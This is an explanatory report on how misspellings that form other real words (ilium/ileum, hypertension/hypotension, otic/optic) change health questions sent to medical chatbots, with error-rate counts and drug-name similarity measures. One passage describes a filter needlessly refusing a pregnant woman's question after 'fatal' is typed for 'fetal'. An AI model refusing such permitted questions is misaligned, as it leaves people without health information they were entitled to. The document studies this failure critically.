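# Spelling errors that change the meaning of health questions put to medical question-answering systems

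## How a spelling error can turn one health question into another

Systems that answer typed or spoken health questions include search tools over vetted pages and general chatbots, which run on a large language model (LLM), a model that has learned to predict text. OpenAI says that more than 40 million people a day consult its chatbot, ChatGPT, about health, according to KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, a 2026 public-radio report. Some of them type while tired or unwell, and some are trying to spell a word they have only heard. A misspelling such as "diabtes" often matters little because the intended word is still recognizable. But sometimes the misspelling is itself a medical word, and the system receives a different question from the one the user meant to ask.

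Suppose a mother wants to ask, "How do I give my son his aural drops?", meaning his ear drops, but types "oral" instead of "aural". The two words sound alike, and *Homophones* (Fred and Bagg, 2014), an editorial in a heart-medicine journal, lists them in a table of medical terms that people mix up for that reason. Her question still makes sense, but it is now about a medicine taken by mouth. A literal answer would tell her to measure the dose, squeeze it gently inside the boy's cheek and let him swallow. Those instructions are right for oral drops, but if she followed them, her son would swallow his ear medicine.

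### Garbled words and changed questions

Researchers have no agreed definition of a misspelling, according to the survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025), so we define three terms here. A nonword error is a misspelling that is not a word, such as "diabtes". A real-word error is a misspelling that is another valid word, such as "dessert" for "desert", an example from *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). We call an error of either kind meaning-changing if the question, as typed or as the system reads it, is then about something else.

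A spelling error can produce a real word without changing the meaning of a question. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, 2026) includes a sample test question that begins "How deed voxelotor affect the patient's scleral icterus". "Deed" is a real word, but nobody would misread the question because of it.

A misspelling that isn't a real word can also change a question's meaning. Adding an h after the p in "dyspasia" gives "dysphasia", difficulty speaking, while adding an l there gives "dysplasia", abnormal cell growth. The letters alone give no reason to prefer either, and if a system silently picks the wrong one, it answers a different question. The University of Toronto's *Intelligent spelling correction* page notes that autocorrect sometimes replaces a nonword with the wrong real word without telling the writer. Jurafsky and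 Martin describe a simple corrector that scores each candidate by how common the word is and how likely the slip is. Given "acress" in a sentence praising a versatile performer, it chooses "across", with a score of 2.8, over "actress", with 2.7. It chooses "actress" only when it also takes the neighbouring words into account.

### Measuring how close two words are

The usual measure of how close two strings are is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. This version is called the Levenshtein distance. In *Addendum to Lecture 3* (Teufel, 2014), "cat" is one edit from "cart" and one from "cut", but two from "act", because swapping adjacent letters takes a deletion and an insertion. Jurafsky's slides also show a variant in which a substitution counts as two edits, and Jurafsky and Martin describe the Damerau-Levenshtein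 distance, which counts a swap as one.

Here is the count for two pairs of medical words, with a dash where a letter drops out.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dysphagia | d | y | s | p | h | a | g | i | a | | | |
| dysphasia | d | y | s | p | h | a | s | i | a | | | |
| edits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | | | |
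| hypertension | h | y | p | e | r | t | e | n | s | i | o | n |
| hypotension | h | y | p | o | – | t | e | n | s | i | o | n |
| edits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dysphagia (difficulty swallowing) is one edit from dysphasia. Hypertension (high blood pressure) and hypotension (low blood pressure) are two edits apart. Hypotension is one letter shorter, so a deletion is necessary, and it has one more o, which requires a second edit.

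"Diabtes" is one edit from "diabetes", and "dysphagia" (difficulty swallowing) is one edit from "dysphasia" (difficulty with speech). The first error is harmless and the second changes the question, yet they get the same score, while the opposites "hypertension" and "hypotension" are two edits apart. Edit distance roughly measures how easily one word can be mistaken for another, but not how the mistake would affect a patient. Finer similarity scores exist for drug names, but they also compare only the names. The blood pressure terms have worried doctors enough that *Commonly used, easily confused* (Frankel and Vecchio, 2010), published in the *BMJ*, proposed dropping "hyper" and "hypo" altogether.

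### Four kinds of slip

Most of the misspelled drug names below come from *An unsupervised and customizable misspelling generator for mining noisy health-related text sources* (2018), which lists variant spellings of common medicines. The list includes oxazepam as a variant of diazepam, but oxazepam is a different sedative. A system that used the list to correct spelling would therefore turn a question about oxazepam into one about diazepam.

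**Homophones** are words that sound alike but differ in spelling. Joshi attributes homophone errors to dictation, fatigue, and a weak grasp of medical terms or of English. Someone who spells Xanax by ear may write "zanax", which a dictionary check would flag. Confusing ileum with ilium is more damaging because both are real words. Radiopaedia's *Ilium vs ileum* explains that the ileum is the last part of the small bowel, the ilium is a bone of the pelvis, and many people pronounce them identically. A dictionary check that includes both words would miss the error in "What should I eat with an inflamed ilium?" Speech recognition software makes similar errors. In *The Multicultural Medical Assistant*, a 2025 study of medical speech recognition, between 68% and 79% of wrongly substituted medical terms, depending on the dataset, differed from the correct term by fewer than five characters.

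**Visually similar characters** are those that a person or a scanner can mistake for one another. They matter when a user copies a name from a label or photographs it. *Techniques for Automatically Correcting Words in Text* (Kukich, 1992) lists confusing O with D, confusing S with 5, and reading "ni" as "m" among the errors that text-recognition machines make. If the "rn" in "corneal" is read as "m", the result is "comeal", a nonword that a dictionary check would catch. Human readers have little trouble with such errors; Sperduti and Moreo give the example "cl0sed", written with a zero.

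Iodine is a harder case because it resembles Lodine, a brand name for the painkiller etodolac. The pair appears in the list of confused drug names from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP, 2024). In many typefaces, "Iodine" with a capital I and "lodine" with a lowercase l look identical on a screen. A dictionary check will flag "lodine" if its word list leaves out brand names, but the nearest correction is then "iodine", which is wrong for anyone asking about Lodine.

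**Swapped characters** occur when someone types the right letters in the wrong order. A typical example is "fluoextine" for the antidepressant fluoxetine, which a dictionary check catches. Pairs of medical terms that differ by a single swap are hard to find, but a swap can also turn a medical term into an everyday word. "What should I do after a nuclear heart scan?" is a question about a test with a radioactive tracer. Swapping the first two letters of "nuclear" produces "unclear", which a dictionary check accepts. The user is now asking what to do after an unclear heart scan, which calls for advice about repeat tests.

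**Dropped characters** come from a missed key or from not knowing the letter is there. Typing "clonazpam" for the sedative clonazepam doesn't produce another word. But dropping the second r from "prostrate" (lying flat or too weak to get up) produces "prostate", a gland. If a son types "father prostate after working in heat, what to do", his question no longer includes the only word that described an emergency. A dictionary check accepts both spellings because both are real words. Dropping the p from "optic" (of the eye) similarly produces "otic" (of the ear).

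These four types leave out some common slips. *Spelling Correction in Healthcare Query-Answer Systems* (Singh, 2026) collected misspellings from questions that real people sent to the US National Library of Medicine. In "tabkets", the writer hit k instead of l. The paper's table lists "hydrslazine", for the blood pressure drug hydralazine, as a deletion, but no letter is missing. The writer hit s instead of the neighbouring a. Such labels are less precise than they seem, and they matter less than whether the error changed the meaning.

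A dictionary check misses spelling errors that produce other valid words. Kukich reports that Peterson estimated the share of such errors by making every possible single-letter error in a large word list and weighting the results by how often people use each word. The share was about 10% with a 50,000-word dictionary and almost 16% with a 350,000-word one. According to Jurafsky and Martin, studies of errors people actually made found a higher share, between 25% and 40%. People's errors aren't random, and substituting one homophone for another always produces a real word.

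A spell checker with a shorter word list misses fewer errors that produce another real word, but this is a poor trade-off in medicine because the list leaves out the rare terms patients ask about. *Pitfalls in Medical Terminology* (Berman, 2014), a pathology blog post, lists pairs such as arteritis and arthritis and explains that spell checkers accept them because the words "are not misspelled".

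### The path from question to answer

A system can misinterpret a question about an inflamed "ilium", typed in place of "ileum", at several stages. Systems differ, but a typical one may correct the spelling before it splits the text into tokens, retrieves documents and writes an answer. It also runs a safety check at some point in this process.

Systems that correct spelling usually start by looking for words that are missing from a word list. "Ilium" is on the list, so the corrector leaves it alone even when the writer meant "ileum". Correctors can also introduce errors through overcorrection, which means changing a word that was already right or choosing the wrong replacement. Jurafsky and Martin note that basic correctors tend to replace rare but correct words with more common ones. A corrector could therefore change "ilium" to "ileum" and turn a question about a broken hip bone into one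 about the bowel.

Next, the language model processes the text as tokens, which are often shorter than a word. A misspelling changes how a word is split into tokens, so the model may receive fragments that have little to do with the intended term. If the error produces another correctly spelled word, the model receives that whole word, which clearly indicates the wrong subject.

Retrieval is the search for passages on which to base the answer. The standard keyword method that Singh tested scores passages by exact word matches, so a garbled word that appears in no passage adds nothing to any passage's score. This hardly matters for "Zolmitriptan tabkets 5mg", because the drug name still matches. With "hydrslazine", the drug name doesn't match, and the search relies on the user's other words. A misspelling that forms another real word, such as "ilium", matches strongly and brings up pages about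 the pelvis.

The model then writes an answer from the question and the retrieved passages. It may work out from "eat" and "inflamed" that the user means the bowel, or it may follow the passages and answer about the hip bone. Safety checks before or after this step look for harmful requests or replies, so they don't flag sound advice about a hip bone.

AI Verify Foundation's *AIDX x Synapxe* (2025) describes a working example, the HealthHub assistant of Synapxe, Singapore's national health technology agency. A transcription service converts speech to text. The text then passes through a step that masks personal details, a content filter and a relevance check before an LLM rewrites it as a search query. Another LLM writes the reply from the masked question and the passages that score well enough. The description includes no separate spelling corrector. The rewriting step could repair a misspelling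 or introduce a wrong term, and the user would not see the change. Because the answering model receives the user's question as well as the passages, it could detect a mismatch between them.

### What can go wrong for the user

The most obvious harm is advice about the wrong drug or organ. With ear and eye drops, the danger depends on the direction of the error. Ear drops put in the eye burn and sting at once and can cause redness, swelling and blurred vision, though the injury is usually temporary, according to *Ear drops in eyes*, a consumer safety notice. Pharmacists have confused "otic" (ear) with "optic" (eye) when labelling prescriptions. Putting eye drops in the ear is less harmful. The American Pharmacists Association's *Prevent administration of ear drops into the eyes* notes that eye drops are gentle and that people sometimes use them in the ears on purpose. So a user who has ear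 drops and asks how to use "optic" drops is in more danger than one who has eye drops and asks about "otic" drops, although both errors involve a single letter.

A spelling error can make a true answer falsely reassuring. For example, someone may mean to ask whether a blood pressure reading of 85 over 50 is hypotension but type "hypertension". The correct answer to the typed question is no, and the user, who is rightly worried about low blood pressure, may not ask anything further.

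In the example of the father in the heat, a question about a collapse brings back a page about a gland, and the urgency is missed. Chatbots can also misjudge urgency when nothing is misspelled. In one study that KIOS reports, they treated 52% of emergency cases as less serious than they were. In another, two people described the same life-threatening condition. One wrote that it was the worst headache of their life, and the chatbot sent them to the emergency room. The other left that phrase out and was told to take aspirin and stay home. OpenAI objected that the first study did not reflect how people use ChatGPT and that the second tested an older version. If leaving out one phrase can change the advice that much, so can a misspelling that turns one word into another. Medical Economics' *Even a small typo can throw off AI medical advice* quotes a researcher who says that failing to recommend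 a visit when the patient needs one is much more harmful than recommending one needlessly.

A spelling error can also cause the opposite failure, a needless refusal. Suppose a pregnant woman wants to ask about the fetal dose from a CT scan, the radiation that reaches the fetus, but types "fatal dose". The words differ by one letter, and Berman (2008) lists them as a pair that people confuse. A filter that screens for self-harm might block the question, and common ways of grading safety could count the refusal as a success. In the HealthHub tests, a system earned the top mark on a five-point scale for declining a request that violates policy and directing the user elsewhere. A grader who saw only the typed words could not tell that this request was innocent.

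### Two standards of robustness

Joshi defines robustness as consistent and accurate performance despite noise, ambiguity or variation in the input. Related work on phrasing uses a similar idea. In *Evaluating Health Question Answering Under Readability-Controlled Style Perturbations*, Rahman and Lybarger (2025) want answers to keep the same meaning when patients ask a question in different styles. *Evaluating Safety of Large Language Models for Patient-facing Medical Question Answering*, by Diekmann, Fensore and colleagues (2025), examines what happens when patients rephrase a question. These tests make a controlled change to the question, called a perturbation, and check whether the answer changes. Under this consistency standard, the answer should stay the same. The standard is right for "diabtes", because any reader can see that the user is asking about diabetes, and a different answer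 would be worse.

A test that rewards models for keeping the same answer after a spelling error assumes that the error doesn't change the question's meaning. Suppose a researcher takes "How do I treat hypotension?", changes the last word to "hypertension", and passes any model whose answer doesn't change. The altered question is identical to one that a person with high blood pressure would type, and a model that passes would give that person advice on raising their blood pressure. No system can give both users the right answer from the same text, so the test should not reward an unchanged answer.

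The system can detect when the rest of the question leaves two readings of a word open. *MedAstra* (2026), a paper on spoken medical questions, describes the same problem in a hypothetical case where the speaker says "hypotension" and the transcript has "hypertension". Identifying both terms as possible does not prove which one the speaker used, and if the question lacks the detail that would distinguish them, the evidence can favour either.

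Which standard applies depends on context. "Prostrate cancer" has only one sensible reading, so the consistency standard holds even though "prostrate" is a real word, and the answer should be the one for prostate cancer. "How do I bring my hypertension up?" has two plausible readings, so a system ought to ask which is meant or cover both. "How do I treat hypertension?" contains no sign of an error. As an illustration, if equal numbers of people ask about high and low blood pressure, and 1 in 100 of each group types the other word, then 99 of every 100 people who type "hypertension" mean it. A system that always checked the word would question those 99 unnecessarily to catch one mistake. It could instead open its answer with "hypertension, or high blood pressure", which adds only four words and gives the person who typed the wrong word a chance to notice.

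Clinicians already do something like this. In Duke Today's *The Hidden Risks of Asking AI for Health Advice* (2026), a surgical resident says of patients, "We read between the lines to understand what they're really asking." *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Pu and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, questions built on a false belief. It holds that a safe reply typically addresses the misconception and then responds to the patient's underlying situation rather than to the question as worded. A patient who misspells a term may have no false belief about which drops are in the bottle, but in both cases the literal question can be the wrong one to answer. A reply such as "Are these drops for the ear or the mouth?" would fail a test that checks only whether the answer stays the same.

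## How often people misspell health terms: records of real queries

The "hypertension" example assumed that 1 in 100 people type the wrong blood pressure term. Nobody has measured the true figure. Researchers have counted misspellings in health questions several times, but most of these counts cover words that look wrong, so they would miss a correctly spelled word like "hypertension" typed by mistake.

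### A count of 104 questions

Singh reported at least one error in 64 (61.5%) of 104 questions that members of the public sent to the US National Library of Medicine. Errors made up 11.0% of all tokens, which here are words set off by spaces or punctuation.

An assessor at the US standards institute, NIST, had rewritten each question as a clean paraphrase, which Singh treated as a record of what the person meant. A program picked out the words in the original question that were not in the paraphrase and checked them against a list of 8,201 words, each of which occurred at least twice in a collection of medical answers. If a word was not on the list either, the program looked for a word in the paraphrase within two edits of it, such as "tablets" for "tabkets".

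Singh defines an error in two conflicting ways. Under the looser definition, an error is any word missing from both places, while the stricter one also requires the word to have a close match in the paraphrase. The 11.0% must come from the looser definition, because Singh also reports that 81.9% of the flagged words had no close match, and the stricter definition would have excluded them.

An average of 1.60 errors per question across 104 questions makes about 166 flagged words, out of roughly 1,500. If 18.1% of them had a close match, about 30 were confirmed misspellings, or 2.0% of all words. Those 30 were in at most 30 questions, so at most 29% of the questions contained a confirmed misspelling, not 61.5%.

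Singh suggests that the other 136 or so include abbreviations such as "NDC", informal expressions and errors spanning several words. Many were probably ordinary words that didn't appear in the medical answers. The list was so short that it lacked "son", which one of the correctors Singh tested changed to "do".

Singh ran the same word-list check on 4,436 health questions taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions, and 10.9% of their words were missing from the list. This time Singh concluded that most of the missing words were valid medical terms, such as "cholecystectomy" (removal of the gallbladder), and multiplied the 10.9% by 18.1% to estimate that about 2% of all the words were misspelled. The same multiplication also reduces the library's 11.0% to about 2%, so Singh's conclusion that the Google queries are far better spelled depends on adjusting only one of the two figures. The conclusion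 may still be true, since autocomplete suggestions are usually spelled correctly, but these numbers don't show it. Singh also presents the 2% as a share of queries, about 88 of the 4,436, when it is a share of words.

The corrected 2.0% is still rough. It leaves out misspelled words that the assessor dropped from the paraphrase, and bad misspellings such as "diareah", one of Singh's own examples, which is three edits from "diarrhea". But it includes "precaution" where the paraphrase has "precautions", which is hardly a spelling error.

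A larger count by hand gives a roughly similar rate. The National Library of Medicine's *Training Set* page describes 471 consumer questions, totaling 24,837 words, in which annotators marked every error. They found 348 nonword spelling errors and 153 real-word ones, together 2.0% of the words. Singh's method misses most real-word errors, so Singh's rate is better compared with that for nonword errors alone, which is 1.4%. Kilicoglu, Fiszman and colleagues had already used the same questions to develop a spelling corrector, described in *An Ensemble Method for Spelling Correction in Consumer Health Questions* (2015).

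### Search logs and teenagers' messages

Search logs are much bigger, but too big to read by hand. Jadhav, Andrews and colleagues (2014), in *Comparative Analysis of Online Health Queries*, studied searches that led people to the Mayo Clinic's health website between June 2011 and May 2013. They checked each query against a dictionary of 275,270 words, including medical ones, and counted the queries in two ways.

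About 31% of distinct queries contained a misspelling, but only about 12% of searches did. The shares differ because many people type the same correct query, while misspellings vary. If 99 people search for "diabetes" and one searches for "diabtes", half of the distinct queries contain a misspelling but only 1% of the searches do. The 12% is therefore the better guide to how often a system will receive a misspelled query. It is close to the 10% to 15% that Cucerzan and Brill estimated for web searches in general in 2004, as cited by Singh.

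Both Mayo Clinic figures depend on which searches entered the data. Jadhav and colleagues took only the million most frequent queries each month from each type of device, so rare misspellings are missing. The data also include only searches that led to the Mayo Clinic's site, so they omit any error that sent someone to a page about a different subject on another site.

The Centre for Research in Applied Linguistics' *Teenage Health Freak Corpus* page reports a much higher error rate per word than the library's annotators found. Researchers at the University of Nottingham checked by hand 300 messages that teenagers sent to an online health adviser between 2004 and 2009, and found 466 errors in 6,139 words, or 7.6%. But 125 of these were chat spellings such as "u" for "you", and 123 were missing apostrophes. Without these, the rate is between 3% and 4%.

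| Count | Texts | What counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh, as published | 104 questions to the library | A word missing from both the word list and the paraphrase | 11.0% of words, 61.5% of questions |
| Singh, close matches only | The same questions | As above, but within two edits of a word in the paraphrase | About 2.0% of words, at most 29% of questions |
| National Library of Medicine | 471 questions to the library | A spelling error that annotators marked | 2.0% of words |
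| Jadhav and colleagues, distinct queries | Searches leading to the Mayo Clinic site | A query with a word missing from the dictionary | About 31% of queries |
| Jadhav and colleagues, all searches | The same searches | As above | About 12% of searches |
| Centre for Research in Applied Linguistics | 300 messages from teenagers | Any unconventional spelling, including chat style | 7.6% of words |

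Much of the spread comes from whether misspellings are counted per word or per message. If 2% of words are misspelled and the errors fall at random, about 6% of three-word searches contain a misspelling, compared with about 65% of 52-word questions, the average length in the library's hand-marked set. People who write long emails may therefore spell just as well as people who type short searches, even though a much larger share of their messages contain an error.

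Jadhav and colleagues found slightly fewer misspellings in searches from phones and tablets than in those from computers, although typing on a small screen is harder. They suggest that autocomplete, spelling suggestions and speech recognition helped. These tools remove nonword errors before the query reaches the log, but the logged word can still be the wrong one. For example, someone who needs "hypotension" might tap "hypertension" in a list of suggestions, and the log would show no misspelling.

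### What people actually misspell

Real questions often contain several errors at once. In a *JAMIA Journal Club* talk, Lu (2019) showed a question from someone whose 82-year-old mother had "anixity", a diagnosis of "early on set deminita", and "seretona syndrome". A person can work out that these mean anxiety, early-onset dementia, and serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction.

Sometimes a question can't be understood without the misspelled word. Kilicoglu, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic annotation of consumer health questions*, reproduce an email about a woman with tuberculosis who was staying with the writer. The writer asks "is this contages", meaning contagious. The words "is this" could begin a question about anything, so a system that doesn't recognize "contages" can't determine what the writer is asking.

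The Centre for Research in Applied Linguistics counted 35 dropped letters, 18 swapped letters, 17 added letters and 14 replaced letters among the typing errors in the teenagers' messages. Errors from spelling by ear, such as "sigerate" for "cigarette", included another 36 added letters and 19 dropped ones. Across both groups, added letters were about as common as dropped ones and roughly three times as common as swaps. A test that only drops and swaps letters therefore leaves out a large part of the spelling errors people make.

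People misspell drug names in many different ways. *An unsupervised and customizable misspelling generator for mining noisy health-related text sources* reports 574 different misspellings of 20 drug names, including 46 for clonazepam alone, found by searching about 10 million tweets and labelling the candidates by hand. These counts don't show how often people use each misspelling, but a second result gives some idea of frequency. A search for the correct spellings of five cancer terms, such as "leukemia" and "metastasis", found 5,579 tweets, and adding misspelled variants raised the total to 7,677. If the extra tweets were all genuine, about 27% of the total had the term only in a misspelled form. That is far above 2%, but the difference is plausible because these words are hard to spell and the 2% covers every word in a question.

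The lists of drug misspellings need to be read with care because they include the names of other drugs. The program that generates them looks for words that have similar spelling and appear in similar contexts. The list for diazepam includes oxazepam, another sedative with a similar name, which the researchers acknowledge is a false positive. Ampicillin, a different antibiotic, appears under penicillin for much the same reason. The list for Adderall, a stimulant, includes "inderall", which is two edits from Adderall but only one from Inderal, a heart and blood pressure drug.

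### Errors that form another word

Counting the words that aren't in a dictionary can't show how often misspellings change a query's meaning. In the Mayo Clinic study, a search for "inflamed ilium" (a hip bone) would count as free of errors if the dictionary included "ilium", even if the person meant "ileum" (part of the small intestine).

Annotators are better at catching misspellings that happen to be real words, because they read the whole sentence. Of the 501 spelling errors in the National Library of Medicine's 471 questions, 153 (31%) were real words, or about one for every three questions. That percentage is within the 25% to 40% that Jurafsky and Martin report for people's spelling errors in general. The annotators also marked 48 errors in which a misplaced or missing space produced real words, such as "on set" for "onset", bringing the total to 201, about a fifth of all the corrections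 they marked.

The library's summary also gives a figure of 964 "real-word corrections". The National Library of Medicine's *Real-word Correction* page shows that this total includes other kinds of error too. Without the real-word errors it is 774, a difference of 190, which is close to the 201 that the annotators marked.

Most of these errors would not mislead a human reader. The National Library of Medicine's *Spelling Error Annotation Guidelines For Consumer Health Text* tell annotators to mark any valid word whose meaning differs from that of the intended word. The examples include "leaver" for "liver" and "lumber" for "lumbar", but also "their" for "there" and "cant" for "cannot". Lu adds "bowl movement" for "bowel movement". The most troublesome example is probably "polyurea", a plastic used in coatings, for "polyuria", which means passing too much urine, because a search tool could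 find many pages about polyurea, some of which might discuss health.

The National Library of Medicine's *Test Set* page describes the library's second annotated collection, which contains 224 questions. The questions needed 974 corrections excluding real-word errors and 1,178 including them, a difference of 204. The library's *Performance Tests on Other Test Sets* page gives scores for the library's spelling corrector on only the terms that are important for understanding the question.

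The scores are percentages, but the counts can be estimated from them. With real-word errors excluded, the corrector detected 82.59% of the errors in important terms, which fits 185 out of 224. (There were also 224 questions, apparently by coincidence.) With real-word errors included, it detected 74.22%, which fits 190 out of 256. The difference between the totals implies about 32 real-word errors in important terms, or one for every seven questions.

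This figure is inferred from rounded scores, and the library chose these questions because they had the most unknown words, so ordinary questions probably have fewer such errors. Some of the 32 may also be as easy to decipher as "bowl movement". Still, it is the closest thing to a count of meaning-changing errors in these collections, and it suggests that such errors are more than an oddity.

Even this count misses some real-word errors, because annotators mark them only when the sentence looks wrong. "How do I treat hypertension?" looks correct even if the user meant another condition. The NIST assessors who wrote Singh's paraphrases had the same problem. Annotated counts therefore cover the errors that readers can correct more completely than the ones most likely to cause a wrong answer. To find the rest, researchers would have to ask people what they meant, or look for users who retype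 a query with a different term a moment later. None of these counts involved either method.

### Languages typed by sound

Most English spelling errors are nonwords, but many people type Chinese by entering the sound of a word in Latin letters and then choosing the characters from a list. A wrong choice is still a real character, so a check for invalid characters misses it, much as an English dictionary check misses "ilium" typed for "ileum".

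*MCSCSet* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2022) is a collection of about 200,000 pairs of correct and misspelled medical queries, built from the logs of Tencent Yidian, a Chinese medical encyclopedia app. About 96% of the errors confuse characters that sound or look alike. In one sound error, the writer asks how to "close pregnancy" instead of how to prevent it. Both verbs are pronounced *bi*, and the result is odd enough for a reader to notice. In one shape error, a question about keeping insulin in the refrigerator becomes a question about keeping it in a water tank.

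The most worrying example is in the remaining 4%. The Chinese word for glucose is literally "grape sugar", and dropping its last character leaves the word for grapes. "Can diabetics take glucose?" becomes "Can diabetics take grapes?", a sensible question with a different answer. Adding a character can also change the meaning, as when a question about the symptoms of smallpox becomes one about trichosanthin, a substance from a medicinal plant.

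The collection can't show how often these errors occur, because annotators with medical training invented an error in a medical term whenever a real query contained none. Jiang and colleagues don't report how many errors were invented, but they note that only a small share of real medical queries contain spelling errors. The 96% therefore partly reflects which mistakes the annotators thought plausible.

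The collection shows that medical spelling errors differ from everyday ones. A corrector trained on general Chinese text scored 79.5 out of 100 on a general test but 26.9 on the medical queries. The score combines the share of errors it fixed with the share of its corrections that were right. The same kind of model scored 80.5 on the medical queries after training on the medical pairs, but 39.8 after training on medical queries with random errors drawn from a general list of confusable characters. Some of the advantage of training on the medical pairs may come from learning the annotators' habits, since the same process produced the training and test queries.

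## Which medical names are close enough to be confused: name comparisons and medication-error records

Records of real queries can easily miss an error that produces another medical term, so it also helps to compare the terms themselves and identify which are similar enough to mix up. Pharmacists and drug regulators have done this for decades. *Cognitive tests predict real-world errors* (Schroeder, Salomon and colleagues, 2016) reports that US pharmacies fill roughly one prescription in a thousand with the wrong drug, and that most of these errors involve names that look or sound alike.

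### Comparing names by spelling and by sound

Edit distance is not adjusted for word length. Zantac (for heartburn) and Xanax (for anxiety) are three edits apart, which is a large difference for names of six and five letters but would be a smaller one for names of eleven. Dividing the distance by the length of the longer name corrects for this. The normalized distance between Zantac and Xanax is 3/6, or 0.5.

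Another method scores two names by doubling the number of neighbouring letter pairs they share and dividing by the total number of pairs in both names. Zantac has five pairs and Xanax has four, but they share only "an", so the score is 2 × 1 / 9, or 0.22. *Automatic identification of confusable drug names* (Kondrak and Dorr, 2006) shows that this method can fail badly. Verelan and Virilon look alike but score 0 because they share no pairs. "Xanex" and "Nexan" get a perfect 1 because they contain the same four pairs in a different order.

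Kondrak and Dorr's own spelling measure, BI-SIM, also compares pairs of letters, but it gives half credit when only one letter of a pair matches. The matches must come in the same order in both names, and an extra symbol at the start of each name makes the first letter count more. The score is the total credit divided by the length of the longer name. Zantac and Xanax have one full match and three half matches, so they score 2.5/6, or 0.42. (The paper's text misprints this as 0.25, but its table has the right figure.) Giving the first letter more weight makes sense because about 74% of the pairs on a list of confused drug names began with the same letter, compared with 6.5% of random pairs.

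ALINE compares the sounds of two names written in phonetic symbols. It describes each sound by how the mouth produces it, for example where the tongue or lips obstruct the air. It then lines up the names so that similar sounds match, and subtracts a penalty from the similarity score for each sound left over. This helps with Xanax and Zantac, which both begin with a "z" sound.

Kondrak and Dorr tested these measures on two lists. The mixed list had 582 names from reports of look-alike and sound-alike mix-ups. The sound-alike list had 83 proposed names, and safety reviewers had identified existing drugs that people might confuse with them. For each name, a measure ranked all the other names by similarity, and the researchers checked what share of the names linked to it by the reports or reviewers were in the top 10.

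| Measure | Partners found, mixed list | Partners found, sound-alike list |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | 75% | 51% |
| Edit distance divided by length | 78% | 56% |
| Shared letter pairs | 64% | 36% |
| BI-SIM | 82% | 48% |
| ALINE | 75% | 58% |
| Average of four measures | 86% | 65% |

BI-SIM and a version of it that compares three letters at a time did best on the mixed list. ALINE beat every spelling measure on the sound-alike list, but it led length-adjusted edit distance by only two points, and Editex, an older sound-based measure, matched it. The average of four measures beat them all, but Kondrak and Dorr chose that combination after seeing the results, which probably exaggerates its advantage.

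All these scores measure how many known partners a method finds, not how many false alarms it raises. Names on the mixed list had only 1.37 known partners on average, so more than eight in ten names in the top-10 lists were not reported partners. For the painkiller Toradol, BI-SIM correctly ranked tramadol first, but it ranked Tobradex, which was not a reported partner, second and Inderal, which was, 151st. An expert reviewing one new drug name can discard the false alarms, but a chatbot that asked users about every similar name would soon annoy them.

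### Hydroxyzine and hydralazine

Hydroxyzine is an antihistamine that doctors prescribe for itching and anxiety, while hydralazine lowers blood pressure. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) includes both in its list of drug names that need to be distinguished. The edit distance between the names is three, since replacing the letters "oxy" in hydroxyzine with "ala" gives hydralazine.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
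|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hydroxyzine | h | y | d | r | o | x | y | z | i | n | e |
| hydralazine | h | y | d | r | a | l | a | z | i | n | e |
| edits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The distance is three, although Singh puts the difference at two characters. Each name has ten pairs of neighbouring letters, and they share six: hy, yd, dr, zi, in and ne. The shared-pair score is therefore 2 × 6 / 20, or 0.6. BI-SIM counts seven full matches and two half matches, for a score of 8/11, or 0.73.

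The miscount matters because Singh's standard corrector accepts replacements up to two edits away. Hydroxyzine and hydralazine are three edits apart, so it can't turn one correctly spelled name into the other. But a misspelling can be within two edits of both. "Hydroxazine" is one edit from hydroxyzine and two from hydralazine, so if the corrector's word list lacked hydroxyzine, it could change the misspelling to hydralazine, a blood pressure drug.

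### The US regulator's similarity scores

FDA reviews the brand names that companies propose for new drugs. It compares each one with existing names using software called POCA (Phonetic and Orthographic Computer Analysis), which draws on Kondrak and Dorr's work. POCA gives each pair of names a spelling score and a sound score from 0 to 100, and averages them into a combined score. According to FDA's *Phonetic and Orthographic Computer Analysis (POCA) Program* page, anyone can run searches online.

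In its guidance for drug companies, FDA divides the combined scores into three bands:

| Combined score | Band | How FDA treats the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 70 or more | High similarity | A concern even if the drugs differ in strength or dose |
| 55 to 69 | Moderate similarity | Reviewers look at features of the names and at whether strengths or doses overlap |
| 54 or less | Low similarity | Usually acceptable, unless other evidence points to confusion |

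For moderately similar names, reviewers check whether both start with the same letter and share a string of at least three letters, because the FDA considers that combination a major contributor to mix-ups. They also look at doses, which usually appear near the name on a prescription but may often be missing from a patient's question.

### Similarity scores of names that people have confused

In *Linguistic Analysis of Generic-Generic Drug Name Pairs Prone to Wrong-Drug Errors*, Karet (2023) used POCA to score 95 pairs of generic names. The pairs came from lists that FDA and the safety institute ISMP keep of names involved in mix-ups. The average combined score was 69.5, just below the high band. About 48% of the pairs scored in the high band, 46% in the moderate and 6% in the low. Scores ranged from 46 for metformin, a diabetes drug, and metronidazole, an antibiotic, to 90 for hydroxyprogesterone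 and medroxyprogesterone.

On average, the two names in a pair shared their first 2.5 letters and their last 3.2. About half the pairs began with at least three identical letters. Hydroxyzine and hydralazine share four letters at each end, more than most pairs. Karet doesn't give their score, but it presumably falls between 60 and 80, because the pair is in neither the full list of pairs that scored 80 or more nor the full list of those that scored 60 or less.

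Karet's study can't show whether a high score predicts mix-ups, because it included only pairs already on the lists, with no comparison group of names that people don't confuse and no count of errors for each pair. Some of the resemblance also comes from naming rules, since 31% of the pairs share a standard word part that marks the type of drug.

A cutoff score would not separate the dangerous pairs from the rest. Of the 95 pairs, 36% scored 65 or less, and Karet notes that almost every proposed generic name has that level of similarity to several existing names. A threshold low enough to catch metformin and metronidazole would flag many harmless pairs. The most similar name is also not always the one that people confuse. For 72% of the names, POCA found another marketed drug more similar than the listed partner.

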